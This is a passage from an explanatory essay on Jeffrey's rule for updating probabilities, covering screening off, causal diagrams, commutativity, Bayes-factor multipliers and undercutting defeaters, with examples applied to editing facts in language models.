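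Since P(E | D) is the new probability of E, this is Jeffrey's rule. The rule is therefore a shortcut for conditioning on the cause of the revision. The condition is also necessary for the shortcut to work for every claim. For the claim "H and E", conditioning on D gives P(H | E and D) · P(E | D), while Jeffrey's rule gives P(H | E) · P(E | D), and the two are equal only if D makes no difference to H once we know E.

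Pettigrew and Weisberg want a shortcut that avoids conditioning on D because a person may never have assigned a probability to D, and because conditioning on it may take too much calculation. In their example of the voter, D is the newspaper column, and the shortcut works if the column is evidence about other races only through whether the first candidate wins. If the columnist's forecast rests on a national swing towards the candidate's party, the column is also direct evidence about the other races, and the voter's conditional probabilities for those races should change.

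The journalist example fails the condition in the same way. The probability of C is 0.85 given R, but 0.30 given both R and the discovery that she is unreliable. Using the partition {reliable, unreliable} fixes the error, because the probability of C is 0.90 if she is reliable and 0.30 if she is not, and the discovery changes neither number. Setting the probability that she is reliable to zero then gives 0.30 for both R and C. This also works for partial doubt. If the probability that she is reliable falls to 0.25, the probabilities of R and C both fall to 0.45, whereas lowering R to 0.45 and applying Jeffrey's rule to {R, not R} would leave C at 0.67.

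The repaired version still uses Jeffrey's rule, but the developer applies it to the journalist's reliability, and the probability of R changes as a result. The developer must therefore know where a claim came from, which is difficult when editing a language model whose training data contain the same claim in many places.

*Updating Probabilities* arrives at a similar condition by considering what a person might observe. It compares a "naive" space, which lists only the possibilities she cares about, with a "sophisticated" one, which also includes the observations she could have made. Jeffrey's rule in the naive space agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated one if a generalised form of "coarsening at random" holds, which means roughly that every possibility in a cell must be equally likely to lead to a given observation. The paper's examples suggest that this condition seldom holds outside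 trivial cases, though it can be realistic when all the possible observations concern the same partition.

*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) shows that even certainty about a claim doesn't settle the ratios among the probabilities of the ways it could be true. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and we become certain that at least one landed heads. If we learn this from a sign held up by someone behind a curtain, the three remaining outcomes are equally likely, so the probability of two heads is 1/3. If we instead see the coin on the left land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is still in the air, the probability of two heads is 1/2. We become certain of the same claim in both cases, but the three outcomes keep their old ratios only when we learn it from the sign.

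Yablo proposes a rule under which an experience can change both the probability of a claim and the probabilities of the different ways it could be true. The orthodox answer is that someone who saw the left-hand coin learned more than "at least one landed heads", and that conditioning on everything she learned gives 1/2. Yablo accepts that nothing is definitively wrong with this answer, but he doubts its value as guidance, because with enough ingenuity one can nearly always find, after the fact, a description of the evidence that yields the desired result. For a developer, both approaches imply that a note reading "R is now 0.30" leaves out information needed to revise anything else.

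### A test with arrows

Checking the screening-off condition directly requires conditional probabilities that people often don't have. Schwan and Stern's *A causal understanding of when and when not to Jeffrey conditionalize* replaces them with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The test determines from the arrows which variables must be independent, using d-separation, a criterion from Judea Pearl's work on causal models.

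To test for d-separation, we check every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Information passes along a path through a chain, X → Y → Z, or a common cause, X ← Y → Z, unless we know Y, which blocks the path. A path through a common effect, X → Y ← Z, is blocked unless we know Y or something caused by Y. A set of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, which makes them independent given what we know.

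To apply the test, one adds a variable D for the learning experience, even if nobody can describe that experience. Jeffrey's rule is appropriate if the revised partition d-separates D from everything else whose probability might change.

Trpin uses a case that passes. Freya, a microbiologist, has a sample of bacteria that is equally likely to be strain A or strain B. Each part of strain A has a certain characteristic with probability 0.75, and every part of strain B has it, so Freya starts out 87.5% confident that a given part has the characteristic. An unclear observation leaves her only 70% confident. The strain affects the characteristic, and the characteristic affects what she sees:

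strain → characteristic → D

Knowing whether the characteristic is present blocks the only path from the strain to D. Freya can therefore keep the same probabilities for the strains given the characteristic, and Jeffrey's rule raises her probability for strain A from 0.50 to 0.60.

The test can fail when the strain affects the observation directly. Suppose the observation is a blurred image, and that images blur with probability 0.2 if the characteristic is present and 0.6 if it is absent, whatever the strain. These numbers reproduce Freya's 70%, and conditioning on the blur also gives 0.60 for strain A. Now suppose that strain B produces a film that clouds the slide, so that its images blur with probability 0.6 even when the characteristic is present. This adds an arrow from the strain to D that bypasses the characteristic. Conditioning on a blurred image now lowers strain A to 0.33 and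 puts the characteristic at 0.83. If Freya fed 0.83 into Jeffrey's rule, she would get 0.52 for strain A, which is slightly higher than before she saw the image, even though the blur favours B by two to one.

The journalist example fails for a less obvious reason. What she wrote about the town hall is a common effect of her reliability and the building's real date. We know what she wrote, which opens a path from the discovery, through her reliability, to C. R isn't on that path, so knowing R doesn't block it.

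When a case passes the test, the diagram can justify keeping the conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the new probability of the cell is right. In the unaltered case, Trpin has Freya inspect 40 different parts of the sample and come away 70% confident each time. Jeffrey's rule leaves her 99% certain of strain A, although the sample is strain B. Trpin counts this against the rule, but much of the error comes from the 70%. That figure is lower than the probability of the characteristic under either strain, so each observation is evidence that the characteristic is absent. With the blur rates above, a sample of strain B would yield a blurred image one time in five, so 40 in a row would be almost impossible.

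Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Separation in the diagram guarantees independence, but variables connected by an open path can also be independent if the effects of two paths cancel out. If strain B's film blurred the image and its larger cells sharpened it by exactly as much, the strain would have no net effect on the blur apart from the characteristic. Philosophers call such a causal system unfaithful. Jeffrey's rule would give the right numbers there, even though the test rules out using it. Schwan and Stern discuss how far such cases weaken their norm. In nature, exact cancellation looks like a coincidence, but engineers sometimes arrange it deliberately, as with a thermostat that offsets the effect of the weather on a room's temperature. A failed test is therefore best treated as a reason to check the actual conditional probabilities.

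### Observing and intervening

A revision can be right for a claim's effects and wrong for its causes. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) illustrates this with an office fire alarm. The probability of a fire is 0.005. The alarm goes off with probability 0.98 if there is a fire and 0.15 if there isn't, so the overall probability that it goes off is 0.154. Alice raises that to 0.80 because her friend Jill, whom she only partly trusts, tells her it went off.

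| Alice's probability for | Before | Jill reports the alarm | Jill reports a malfunction that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fire | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| heat in the building | 0.055 | 0.074 | 0.055 |
| an evacuation | 0.160 | 0.786 | 0.786 |

If Jill reports only the alarm, Alice should use Jeffrey's rule, which makes fire five times as probable. If Jill attributes the alarm to a malfunction, it is no longer a sign of fire, but people will still leave the building. Gebharter and colleagues represent the malfunction as an intervention by deleting the arrow from fire to alarm and then raising the alarm's probability. Using Jeffrey's rule on {alarm, no alarm} in this case would still give the right probability of evacuation, but it would wrongly raise the probability of fire.

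When a developer edits a network's weights to change one fact, whether C should also change depends on what the developer found out about the journalist or the mayor. The edit is an intervention on the model, not on the town its beliefs are about, so it doesn't follow that only the consequences of that fact should change. The comparison with a malfunction fits better when the developer wants the model to reason about a hypothetical, such as what would follow if the town had a different mayor.

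Gebharter and colleagues also offer a causal justification of rigidity. They rewrite Alice's model with the alarm at the start, as the probability of the alarm, the probability of fire given the alarm, and so on. Changing the probability of the alarm while leaving the others unchanged gives Jeffrey's rule. They connect this with modularity, Pearl's idea that each causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

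For the evacuation, this is a good reason to keep the conditional probability, since people respond to the alarm whatever set it off. It is a weaker reason for the fire, because alarms don't cause fires. As Gebharter and colleagues acknowledge, the rewritten model is a device for calculation, not a causal diagram. Any probability distribution can be rewritten in this way. Doing so shows that Alice can change the alarm's probability without changing anything else in the model, but it doesn't show whether Jill's message calls for that change, which is what screening off was meant to determine.

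### When the news is a conditional probability

In van Fraassen's original version of the puzzle, Judy Benjamin is a soldier dropped at the centre of a territory with a Red half and a Blue half, each divided into a Second Company area and a Headquarters area. She thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters. A radio message then tells her that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area. The message doesn't give her a probability for any cell.

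If her probability of being in Red territory stays at one half, and everything else stays as close to the original as the message allows, the two Red quarters get 3/8 and 1/8 and each Blue quarter keeps 1/4. In 2005 the philosopher Richard Bradley described the general rule under the name Adams conditioning. When the probability of B given A changes to p′, the new probability of any claim X is

P′(X) = P(X | A and B) · P(A) · p′ + P(X | A and not B) · P(A) · (1 − p′) + P(X and not A)

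This is Jeffrey's rule on a partition with three cells, "A and B", "A and not B" and "not A", plus the assumption that the probability of A doesn't change. The assumption needs a justification, and other methods besides minimising KL divergence also violate it. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, give a formula for how much minimising various measures of distance lowers Judy's probability of being in Red territory. Minimising KL divergence lowers it from 0.50 to 0.47, minimising the Hellinger distance lowers it to 0.48, and minimising the chi-squared divergence lowers it to 0.44. All three methods yield Jeffrey's rule when the new information is the probability of a cell, so the results about the smallest change give no grounds for choosing among them here.

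One measure, which Eva and colleagues call the inverse KL divergence, leaves Red at 0.50. It swaps the two distributions, so that one minimises D(P ‖ Q) instead of D(Q ‖ P). As in the proof for Jeffrey's rule, the divergence can be split into a part between cells and a part inside them, here with Red and Blue as the cells. In the usual version, the change that the message requires inside Red adds about 0.13 nats multiplied by the new probability of Red, so making Red less probable reduces this term. In the inverse version, the term for the change inside Red is multiplied by the old probability, which is fixed. Changing Red's probability therefore doesn't reduce it, and the divergence is smallest when Red stays where it was.

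Eva and colleagues have a more general argument for the inverse measure. They want an update that agrees with Jeffrey's rule and minimises expected inaccuracy on a strictly proper measure. They show that, within the broad family of divergences they consider, only the inverse KL divergence meets both requirements. It corresponds to the logarithmic measure of inaccuracy, which Levinstein favoured. Using the inverse divergence also avoids Gaifman and Vasudevan's objection, because Judy can no longer foresee a fall in her confidence. In the earlier example about truck's share, it would leave automobile at 0.90.

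But sometimes the probability of A should change. Eva and colleagues describe a scientist, Lena, who learns that her hypothesis makes an experimental result E much more probable than she had thought. If she already expected E, the hypothesis now fits her other beliefs better, and she should become more confident in it. If she expected E not to happen, she should become less confident. If she had no view about E, her confidence should stay the same. The inverse divergence by itself leaves her confidence unchanged in all three cases.

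Their reply separates interpreting the news from updating on it. Lena first decides whether the news counts for or against her hypothesis, and adds that as a constraint. She then minimises the inverse divergence subject to all her constraints. In the simplest version, the probability of the hypothesis must rise if her probability for E is above one half, fall if it is below, and stay the same if it is one half. A second version replaces the single threshold of one half with a range of middle values.

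First, the constraint requires the hypothesis to become more probable but doesn't specify by how much. A smaller increase always gives a smaller divergence, so no update that meets the constraint is the closest. Second, the source of Lena's confidence in E matters, not its level.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence about E, Lena gave her hypothesis a probability of 0.50 and thought E had probability 0.1 if the hypothesis was true and 0.5 if it was false. She then had an experience that was four times as probable if E will happen as if it won't, and that bore on the hypothesis only through E. This lowered her probability for the hypothesis to 0.34. When an assistant corrects the 0.1 to 0.9, she can redo the calculation and get 0.60. If the experience had pointed equally strongly against E, the correction would have lowered her probability for the hypothesis from 0.60 to 0.34. Without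 any such experience, it would have stayed at 0.50. Before the correction, her probability for E would then have been 0.30, purely because of what the theories predicted, and the simplest version of the strategy would have made her lower her probability for the hypothesis for no reason.

The origin of news matters even when the news rules something out completely. Eva and colleagues describe a case where Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel, outside or, if it rains, indoors. Marian learns that a wedding party has booked the indoor area, and tells Sarah that if it rains, they can't have their drinks. Suppose Sarah thought rain was 30% likely and a wedding 10% likely, regarded the two as unrelated, and was sure of the drinks unless both happened. If she conditions only on "it won't both rain and have us drinking at the hotel", her probability for rain drops to 4%. Eva and colleagues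 point out that she has also learned that something will prevent them from sitting indoors, and that this has nothing to do with the weather. If she conditions on that as well, her probability for rain stays at 30%.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when a model's inputs come from a different population than its training data. Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change but the probability of each label given an input stays the same, while under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the probability of each input given a label stays the same. Both are Jeffrey updates, the first on a partition of the inputs and the second on a partition of the labels, and in general they can't both be right.

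The direction of causation usually determines which conditional probabilities to keep fixed. If a clinic starts to attract older patients, the risk of illness at each age can stay the same, because age affects illness and the change was in the patients' ages. With an infection, the label (flu) causes the input (a cough). Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and 80% of patients with flu and 20% of the others have a cough. Then 26% of all patients have a cough, and a patient with a cough has flu with probability 0.31. An outbreak then raises the share with flu to 40%. Flu causes coughs as often as before, so the overall rate of coughing rises to 44%, and a patient with a cough now has flu with probability 0.73. A model that still used 0.31 would underestimate the number of coughing patients with flu by more than half.

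Someone who saw only the rise in coughing and applied Jeffrey's rule to {cough, no cough} would conclude that 15% of patients have flu. If dust from building work had caused the extra coughing, the right answer would still be 10%. Neither kind of shift would describe this case, because dust adds a new cause of coughing and so changes both how often people without flu cough and the share of coughing patients who have flu.

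For a classifier of photographs, causation runs from the object to the picture, which makes label shift the natural model when users start to photograph different things. If w(y) is the new frequency of label y divided by its old frequency, the corrected probability for a photograph x is

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · w(y) / Σ p(z | x) · w(z)

where the sum runs over all labels z. This is tilting, with the change in frequency as the weight. If people stop sending photographs of cars, and ships and trucks keep their relative frequency, the weight on automobile is zero and the other two weights are equal. The formula then reduces to renormalisation, which is exactly right for every photograph that can still arrive.

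A legal order to remove "automobile" is not such a shift, and screening off can't settle the behavioural question of whether the classifier should then output "ship" or "truck". The label might also be removed because a careless annotator applied it. If the same annotator labelled the trucks, the classifier's probabilities for "truck" are suspect too, just as C was once the journalist had proved unreliable.

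## The case for keeping the weight of the evidence fixed

Jeffrey's rule calculates the other probabilities from new probabilities for the cells, but it doesn't determine those new probabilities. This matters little for a single update, but developers often make several, and the result can then depend on the order.

Suppose two claims, E and F, tend to be true or false together, and someone gives each a probability of 0.50. One experience leads her to put E at 0.80, and another leads her to put F at 0.30. The table shows the results of applying Jeffrey's rule to these two changes in each order.

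| | E and F | E only | F only | Neither | P(E) | P(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E set to 0.80, then F to 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| F set to 0.30, then E to 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

Raising E to 0.80 also raises F to 0.68, because the two are positively correlated. Lowering F to 0.30 then reduces E to 0.63. If F is lowered to 0.30 first, E falls to 0.38, and raising E to 0.80 then brings F back up to 0.52. In either order, the second revision holds exactly and partly undoes the first. If both revisions had been to E, the second would have replaced the first.

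Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. Ordinary conditioning always commutes, because conditioning on E and then on F gives the probabilities conditional on "E and F", and so does conditioning in the reverse order. Jeffrey's rule doesn't always commute, and some philosophers consider this a defect. They say the order in which someone gets the same two pieces of evidence shouldn't matter.

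Diaconis and Zabell showed that two updates by Jeffrey's rule commute exactly when each update leaves the probability of every cell in the other's partition unchanged, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. For two yes-or-no claims whose probabilities both change, the order of the updates therefore matters if and only if the claims are dependent.

### Field's multiplier

The objection depends on the assumption that learning the same thing means arriving at the same probability. Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* calls this assumption "profoundly mistaken" and reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already explained why in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A probability of 0.30 for F reflects everything the person knows about F, including what she knew before the latest experience. Taking F from 0.50 to 0.30 divides its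 odds by about 2.3, while taking it from 0.68 to 0.30 divides them by about 5, which requires much stronger evidence. The last two rows of the table therefore don't show the same evidence received in two different orders.

Field's remedy is to keep each experience's Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds, instead of the probability it produces. Going from 0.50 to 0.80 multiplies the odds on E by 4, and going from 0.50 to 0.30 multiplies the odds on F by 3/7. The person ends with the same probabilities whichever factor she applies first. If she starts with E, E rises to 0.80 and F to 0.68, and multiplying the odds on F by 3/7 then lowers F to 0.48 and E to 0.71. If she starts with F, F falls to 0.30 and E to 0.38, and multiplying the odds on E by 4 then raises E to 0.71 and F to 0.48.

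For a partition with any number of cells, Field's version of the rule gives each cell Eᵢ a positive weight Gᵢ:

P′(A) = Σᵢ Gᵢ · P(A and Eᵢ) / Σᵢ Gᵢ · P(Eᵢ)

Only the ratios between the weights matter, so weights of 4 for E and 1 for "not E" have the same effect as 2 and 1/2. The ratio of two weights is the Bayes factor between their cells. A second update, on a partition with cells Fⱼ and weights gⱼ, multiplies the probabilities again. After both updates, the probability of each possibility is proportional to its original probability times Gᵢ times gⱼ, so the order of the updates makes no difference.

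Field's proposal is Jeffrey's rule with only the form of the input changed, because every possibility in a cell still gets the same weight. It is therefore compatible with the case for fixed ratios, and it still requires the partition to screen off whatever caused the update.

Jeffrey, looking for something simpler than odds, proposed dividing each cell's new probability by its old one and carrying over the quotients. In the example, lowering F from 0.68 to 0.30 multiplies the probability of F by about 0.44 and that of "not F" by about 2.19. If we apply those quotients to the original distribution, where each has probability 0.50, "not F" gets a probability of 1.09, which is impossible. A quotient of 2 can apply only to a cell with a probability of one half or less, so quotients from one starting distribution can't always be applied to another.

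Jeffrey's published example had the same flaw, but its intermediate probabilities summed to only about 1.009, and arithmetic slips in his table helped hide the problem. When he learned of it, he proposed rescaling those probabilities to sum to one. He never discussed this in print, and Wagner wrote the postscript to record it. Rescaling changes both quotients but preserves their ratio, which is the Bayes factor, so Jeffrey's repaired proposal agrees with Field's.

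Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, turned Field's observation into a theorem. Suppose someone updates on two partitions in one order, then starts again from the same initial probabilities and updates in the other order. If each update has the same Bayes factors in both orders, the final probabilities agree. The converse also holds if, for any two cells of one partition, some cell of the other is compatible with both. In that case, the updates commute only if the Bayes factors are kept fixed. The example meets this condition because E and "not E" are both compatible with F.

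Wagner's uniformity rule is to represent the same learning by the same Bayes factors. *Comments on Carl Wagner's Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity* (Petersen, 2008) describes two further results in its favour. One uses a distance measure proposed by Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche, which is the log of the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which the probability of any possibility changed. On this measure, people who apply the same Bayes factors move the same distance wherever they start. For example, if one classifier gives automobile a probability of 0.90 and another gives it 0.50, dividing the odds on automobile by nine moves both by log 9, or about 2.2. Measured by KL divergence, the first change is 0.51 nats and the second is 0.37.

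The other result concerns groups that combine their opinions. If two forecasters receive news when they are about to pool their probabilities, the result shouldn't depend on whether they pool before or after using it. Wagner showed that a pooling method passes this test for ordinary evidence if and only if it passes for Jeffrey's rule with Bayes factors as the input. Suppose the forecasters start at 0.90 and 0.50, and the news divides each forecaster's odds by nine. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.25 in either order. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.21 if they pool before using the news and 0.30 if they pool afterwards.

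### Garber's repeated glance

In 1980 the philosopher Daniel Garber raised an objection that led many philosophers to ignore Field's proposal. Field took the multiplier to measure the direct effect of a stimulus on a person, so the same stimulus should always have the same multiplier. Suppose someone glances at a tablecloth in a dim room, and her probability that it is green rises from 0.20 to 0.40. This multiplies her odds by 8/3. If she looks again and nothing has changed, another 8/3 takes her to 0.64. Three glances take her to 0.83 and five to 0.97, so she could become practically certain of the colour just by repeating the same glance.

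Wagner replies that "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every multiplier after the first equals one. This makes sense in Bayesian terms. The multiplier for another glance is the probability of that view of the cloth if the cloth is green, divided by its probability if the cloth isn't green, both given what the person has already seen. As long as the light and the cloth stay the same, she will see the same thing again whatever the colour is, so the two probabilities are equal and their ratio is one.

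The reply saves the arithmetic but gives up part of what Field wanted, a multiplier that depends only on the stimulus. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a blog post, argues that the person's current probabilities don't determine the multiplier either. If a probability of 0.40 came from an earlier glance at the cloth, looking again should change almost nothing, but if it came from something a friend said, a look should matter. Someone with a detailed memory of the earlier glance could tell the difference. But Jeffrey designed his rule for experiences that people can't describe exactly, so according to the post, the memory probably wouldn't contain enough detail.

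The post also points out that Garber's case falls outside Wagner's theorem, because both glances bear on the same partition and no cell overlaps two others. Suppose that whichever glance comes first multiplies the odds by 8/3 and the second leaves them unchanged. The person ends at 0.40 in either order, even though each glance's multiplier depends on its position. Commutativity therefore doesn't force anyone to count the same glance repeatedly. Jonathan Weisberg has nevertheless used Wagner's theorem to build a wider dilemma for Jeffrey's rule.

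Frank Döring's example of a shirt, which Petersen discusses, seems to show that the same experience can have different multipliers for different people. One person is fairly sure that a shirt is blue, and another is fairly sure that it isn't. Under a neon light, it looks the same bluish green to both. The first should become less confident that it is blue, and the second more confident. Their odds on "blue" move in opposite directions, so by the uniformity rule they didn't learn the same thing, even though they had the same experience.

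A finer partition removes much of the difficulty. Suppose the shirt is 10 times as likely to look that way if it is blue as if it is red, and 40 times as likely if it is green. The person who expects blue starts with 0.90 for blue, 0.09 for green and 0.01 for red, and the other starts with 0.10 for blue, 0.05 for green and 0.85 for red. Applying the same three weights lowers the probability of blue from 0.90 to 0.71 for the first person and raises it from 0.10 to 0.26 for the second. The multiplier for "blue" against "not blue" differed because the first person's "not blue" meant mostly green and the second's meant mostly red. A multiplier transfers from one set of beliefs to another only if the cells it compares contain the same mixture of possibilities, or if the evidence is equally likely under every possibility within each cell.

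### Lange's defence and Cassell's reply

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends Jeffrey's rule by distinguishing the probabilities from the experiences that produce them. Swapping "E is 0.80" and "F is 0.30" doesn't swap the experiences that led to those numbers. In the opening example, an experience that lowers F to 0.30 after E has risen must be about twice as strong as one that produces 0.30 at the start. The critics have shown that different sequences of experience can lead to different beliefs, which isn't a defect in the rule.

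Daniel Osherson makes a similar point with an example about rain. Seeing a patch of sky raises someone's probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.70, which multiplies the odds by 7/3. If a weather report had first lowered her probability to 0.30, the same sky would have raised it only to 0.50. Osherson concludes that if she still went to 0.70, she must have seen a more threatening sky.

Lange applies the same reasoning to Brian Skyrms's worry about crows. If someone glimpses a crow in the dark and assigns only a low probability to its being black, this seems to count against the hypothesis that all crows are black. Skyrms remarked that he "could disconfirm lots of theories just by running around at night". Lange answers that if the bird looked the way any dark object would in that light, the glimpse should slightly raise the odds that it is black. The mistake is to base the probability on the quality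 of the view and ignore what one already believed. Freya, the microbiologist in Trpin's example, makes the same mistake when she returns to 70% after each unclear observation.

It is less clear that order should never matter. Roger Rosenkrantz imagines a child who has knocked over a jar of paint and wonders whether a spanking will follow. A scowl followed by laughter is good news, but laughter followed by a scowl is bad. Lange replies that these are different pieces of evidence, since the face relaxes in one case and hardens in the other. Petersen finds this too simple, because a film of one change could be a film of the other played backwards, with the child seeing the same expressions in reverse order. In another of Döring's cases, an investigator estimates where a bomb went off in an aeroplane from the rows of seats that survived. The order in which the investigator notices the rows plainly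 shouldn't matter, so "row 10, then row 20" shouldn't count as different evidence from "row 20, then row 10".

Both cases fit the multiplier view if a multiplier can depend on what came before. Laughter after a scowl suggests that the anger has passed, while a scowl after laughter suggests that it has begun. The state of the seats, by contrast, is the same whenever the investigator looks at them.

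Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, argues that Lange's defence fails in general because it succeeds only by making the inputs to Jeffrey's rule defective in a way that the inputs to ordinary conditioning are not. The input to ordinary conditioning is a proposition, such as "E is true", which means the same thing anywhere in a sequence. On Lange's account, "E is 0.80" represents different experiences at different points in a sequence, so the number doesn't identify what the person learned. Cassell concludes that the framework is defective because either its inputs don't commute or the ones that do are of the wrong kind.

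Her argument is effective against Jeffrey's rule as a complete account of learning from experience. It is less effective against a more modest use of the rule, in which a person has already weighed everything and only needs to bring her other beliefs into line. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), which adapts the rule to a system that ranks beliefs by orders of magnitude, describes its input as "all things considered". There is no reason to expect such a judgment to mean the same thing if it is moved earlier in the sequence, before some of those things were known.

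### Pearl's rule and repeated tests

Judea Pearl's method for uncertain evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Successive ratios multiply, so the order of the updates doesn't affect the result. Jacobs and Stein (2023), in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming*, compare this method with Jeffrey's rule on a medical example. A disease affects 5% of people. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and negative for 95% of those who don't. Someone takes the test three times and gets two positive results and one negative.

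Pearl's method starts from odds of 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a negative one by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. The three results, in any order, bring the odds to about 1.8 to 1, so the probability of disease is 64%.

Jeffrey's rule treats the results as a distribution, with a probability of two thirds for "positive" and one third for "negative". The probability of disease is 49% given a positive test and 0.6% given a negative one, and the average weighted by those proportions is 33%. The order doesn't matter here either, because the rule uses only the overall proportions. It would matter if someone set the probability of disease to 49% after each positive result and to 0.6% after each negative one, because the final probability would then depend only on the last test.

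Jacobs and Stein also give a program that yields a third answer, a 9% probability of disease. The program simulates patients who take one test each, compares each simulated result with one drawn at random from the three real ones, and keeps the patients whose results match. This has the same effect as doubling the odds of a positive result on a single test. Before the test, the probability of a positive result is 9%. Doubling the odds raises it to 17%, whereas Jeffrey's rule sets it to 67%. A nurse who reads a faded test strip as "two to one for positive" could mean either that the marks are twice as likely on a positive strip as on a negative one, or that, having considered everything, she is two-thirds sure the strip is positive. The probability of disease is 9% in the first case and 33% in the second.

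The gap between the methods grows with the number of tests. With 2,000 positive results and 1,000 negative ones, Pearl's rule gives a probability of almost 100%, while Jeffrey's rule still gives 33%. Jacobs and Stein suggest using Pearl's rule for questions about an individual and Jeffrey's for questions about a population.

Neither figure is convincing for 3,000 tests of one person. Someone with the disease should test positive about 2,700 times and someone without it about 150 times, so 2,000 positive results would suggest that the stated error rates are wrong or that the same fault affects many of the tests. Pearl's method treats each error as independent, so it runs into Garber's problem again. If 3,000 people each took one test, two thirds of the results should be positive when about 73% of the people have the disease. The repeated procedure that Pinzón and Palamidessi analyse moves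 towards this 73%, and Jeffrey's 33% is the result of only one step.

### Targets and multipliers

A developer who wants an answer to be "5% likely" sets a target, like someone who assigns E a probability of 0.80. A developer who wants it to be "ten times less likely" sets a multiplier. The two instructions can produce the same distribution after a single update, but their results differ once the developer adds other updates.

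Suppose half of a chatbot's answers contain a disclaimer and half are long, with the same overlap as E and F. One team wants disclaimers in 5% of answers, and another wants 80% of answers to be long. If the length team goes last, 80% of answers are long, but disclaimers rise back to 14% because long answers tend to contain them. If the length team goes first, disclaimers end at 5%, but only 52% of answers are long. If the teams instead divide the odds of a disclaimer by ten and multiply the odds of a long answer by four, either order gives 18% with disclaimers and 58% long, though neither team reaches its target.

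Teams that need both targets can alternate between the two Jeffrey updates. The chatbot's distribution then converges to one with exactly 5% disclaimers and 80% long answers, and the limit is the same whichever update comes first.

"Ten times less likely" is also ambiguous, because it could mean dividing either the probability or the odds by ten. For an answer with probability 0.90, the first gives 0.09 and the second gives 0.47. For an answer at 0.05, the difference is negligible. In general, only dividing the odds gives the same result whatever order the revisions are made in. Dividing the probability fails for the same reason that Jeffrey's quotients did.

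The two kinds of instruction also differ when one is repeated by mistake. Setting an answer's probability to 5% twice leaves it at 5%, but dividing its odds by ten twice divides them by a hundred, which lowers a probability of 90% to 8%. Developers who use multipliers therefore need a record of past updates, because the probability alone doesn't show whether a multiplier has already been applied. The person looking at the tablecloth similarly needs to remember that she has looked before.

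Removing a label entirely avoids the issue, because setting its probability to zero is the same as multiplying its odds by zero. If a developer deletes "automobile" and "ship" from a larger set of labels, the order doesn't affect the result, and neither does deleting one of them a second time.

In its ideal form, preference training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on the reward. Training on one reward and then another applies both weights, so the order wouldn't matter if training reached the optimum, though trained networks may behave differently. A fact edit that must make the new answer nearly certain instead sets a target for that answer's probability. Later preference training can unintentionally move the probability away from this target, so the developer should check the edit again afterwards.

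## The case for leaving every conditional probability open to revision

How much a second glance at the tablecloth should count depends on what the person already believes about the first. Confirmational holism is the general claim that how far any experience supports a belief depends on background beliefs. The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1992 that Jeffrey's rule leaves out how a person's background beliefs shape the new probabilities for the cells. This didn't bother Jeffrey, who, according to Konek's *The Art of Learning*, thought that turning what one sees into sensible probabilities was a skill people acquire in a laboratory or a doctoral programme, and one that formal theories don't cover.

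Background beliefs can also change after the experience. In Konek's example, someone who has been reading for an hour feels his left arm tingle and fears a heart attack. The fear subsides when a stranger points out that he has been leaning on his left elbow, which can pinch a nerve. Before the tingling, he would have rightly said that leaning on an elbow is no evidence about heart attacks, but once his arm tingles, the leaning greatly weakens his reason to fear one because it explains the tingling.

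Philosophers call such a discovery an undercutting defeater. It undermines the support an experience gives to a belief, whereas a normal heart trace would be evidence against the heart attack itself. Konek thinks that nearly every experience creates potential defeaters of this kind, because some fault in how we form beliefs could nearly always have produced the same change of mind. If he is right, claims that were irrelevant to a belief regularly become relevant to it, and Jeffrey's rule has trouble handling such changes.

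### The jelly bean

Jonathan Weisberg made the problem precise in 2009 with an example. Someone sees a jelly bean that looks red, then discovers that the room's light is tinted red, so the bean might have looked red whatever its colour.

Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.50 that the bean is red and 0.20 that the light is tinted, and considers the two unrelated. Looking at the bean raises her probability that it is red to 0.80.

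| Her probability for | Before looking | After, by Jeffrey's rule | After a sensible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| tinted light | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| red, given tinted light | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| red, given ordinary light | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| tinted light, given not red | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If she used Jeffrey's rule on {red, not red}, learning about the light leaves her probability for red at 0.80, when it should return to 0.50. The sensible update allows this and still gives red an overall probability of 0.80, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.80. It violates rigidity, as the last row shows, because if the bean turns out not to be red, something must have made it look red, and the light is an obvious candidate.

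Both updates give the same probability that the bean is red until she learns about the light, so the mistake is easy to miss. Minimising KL divergence favours Jeffrey's rule, which moves her 0.19 nats from her original beliefs, over the sensible update, which moves her 0.25. But Jeffrey's rule leaves her with a belief that she can't later undermine.

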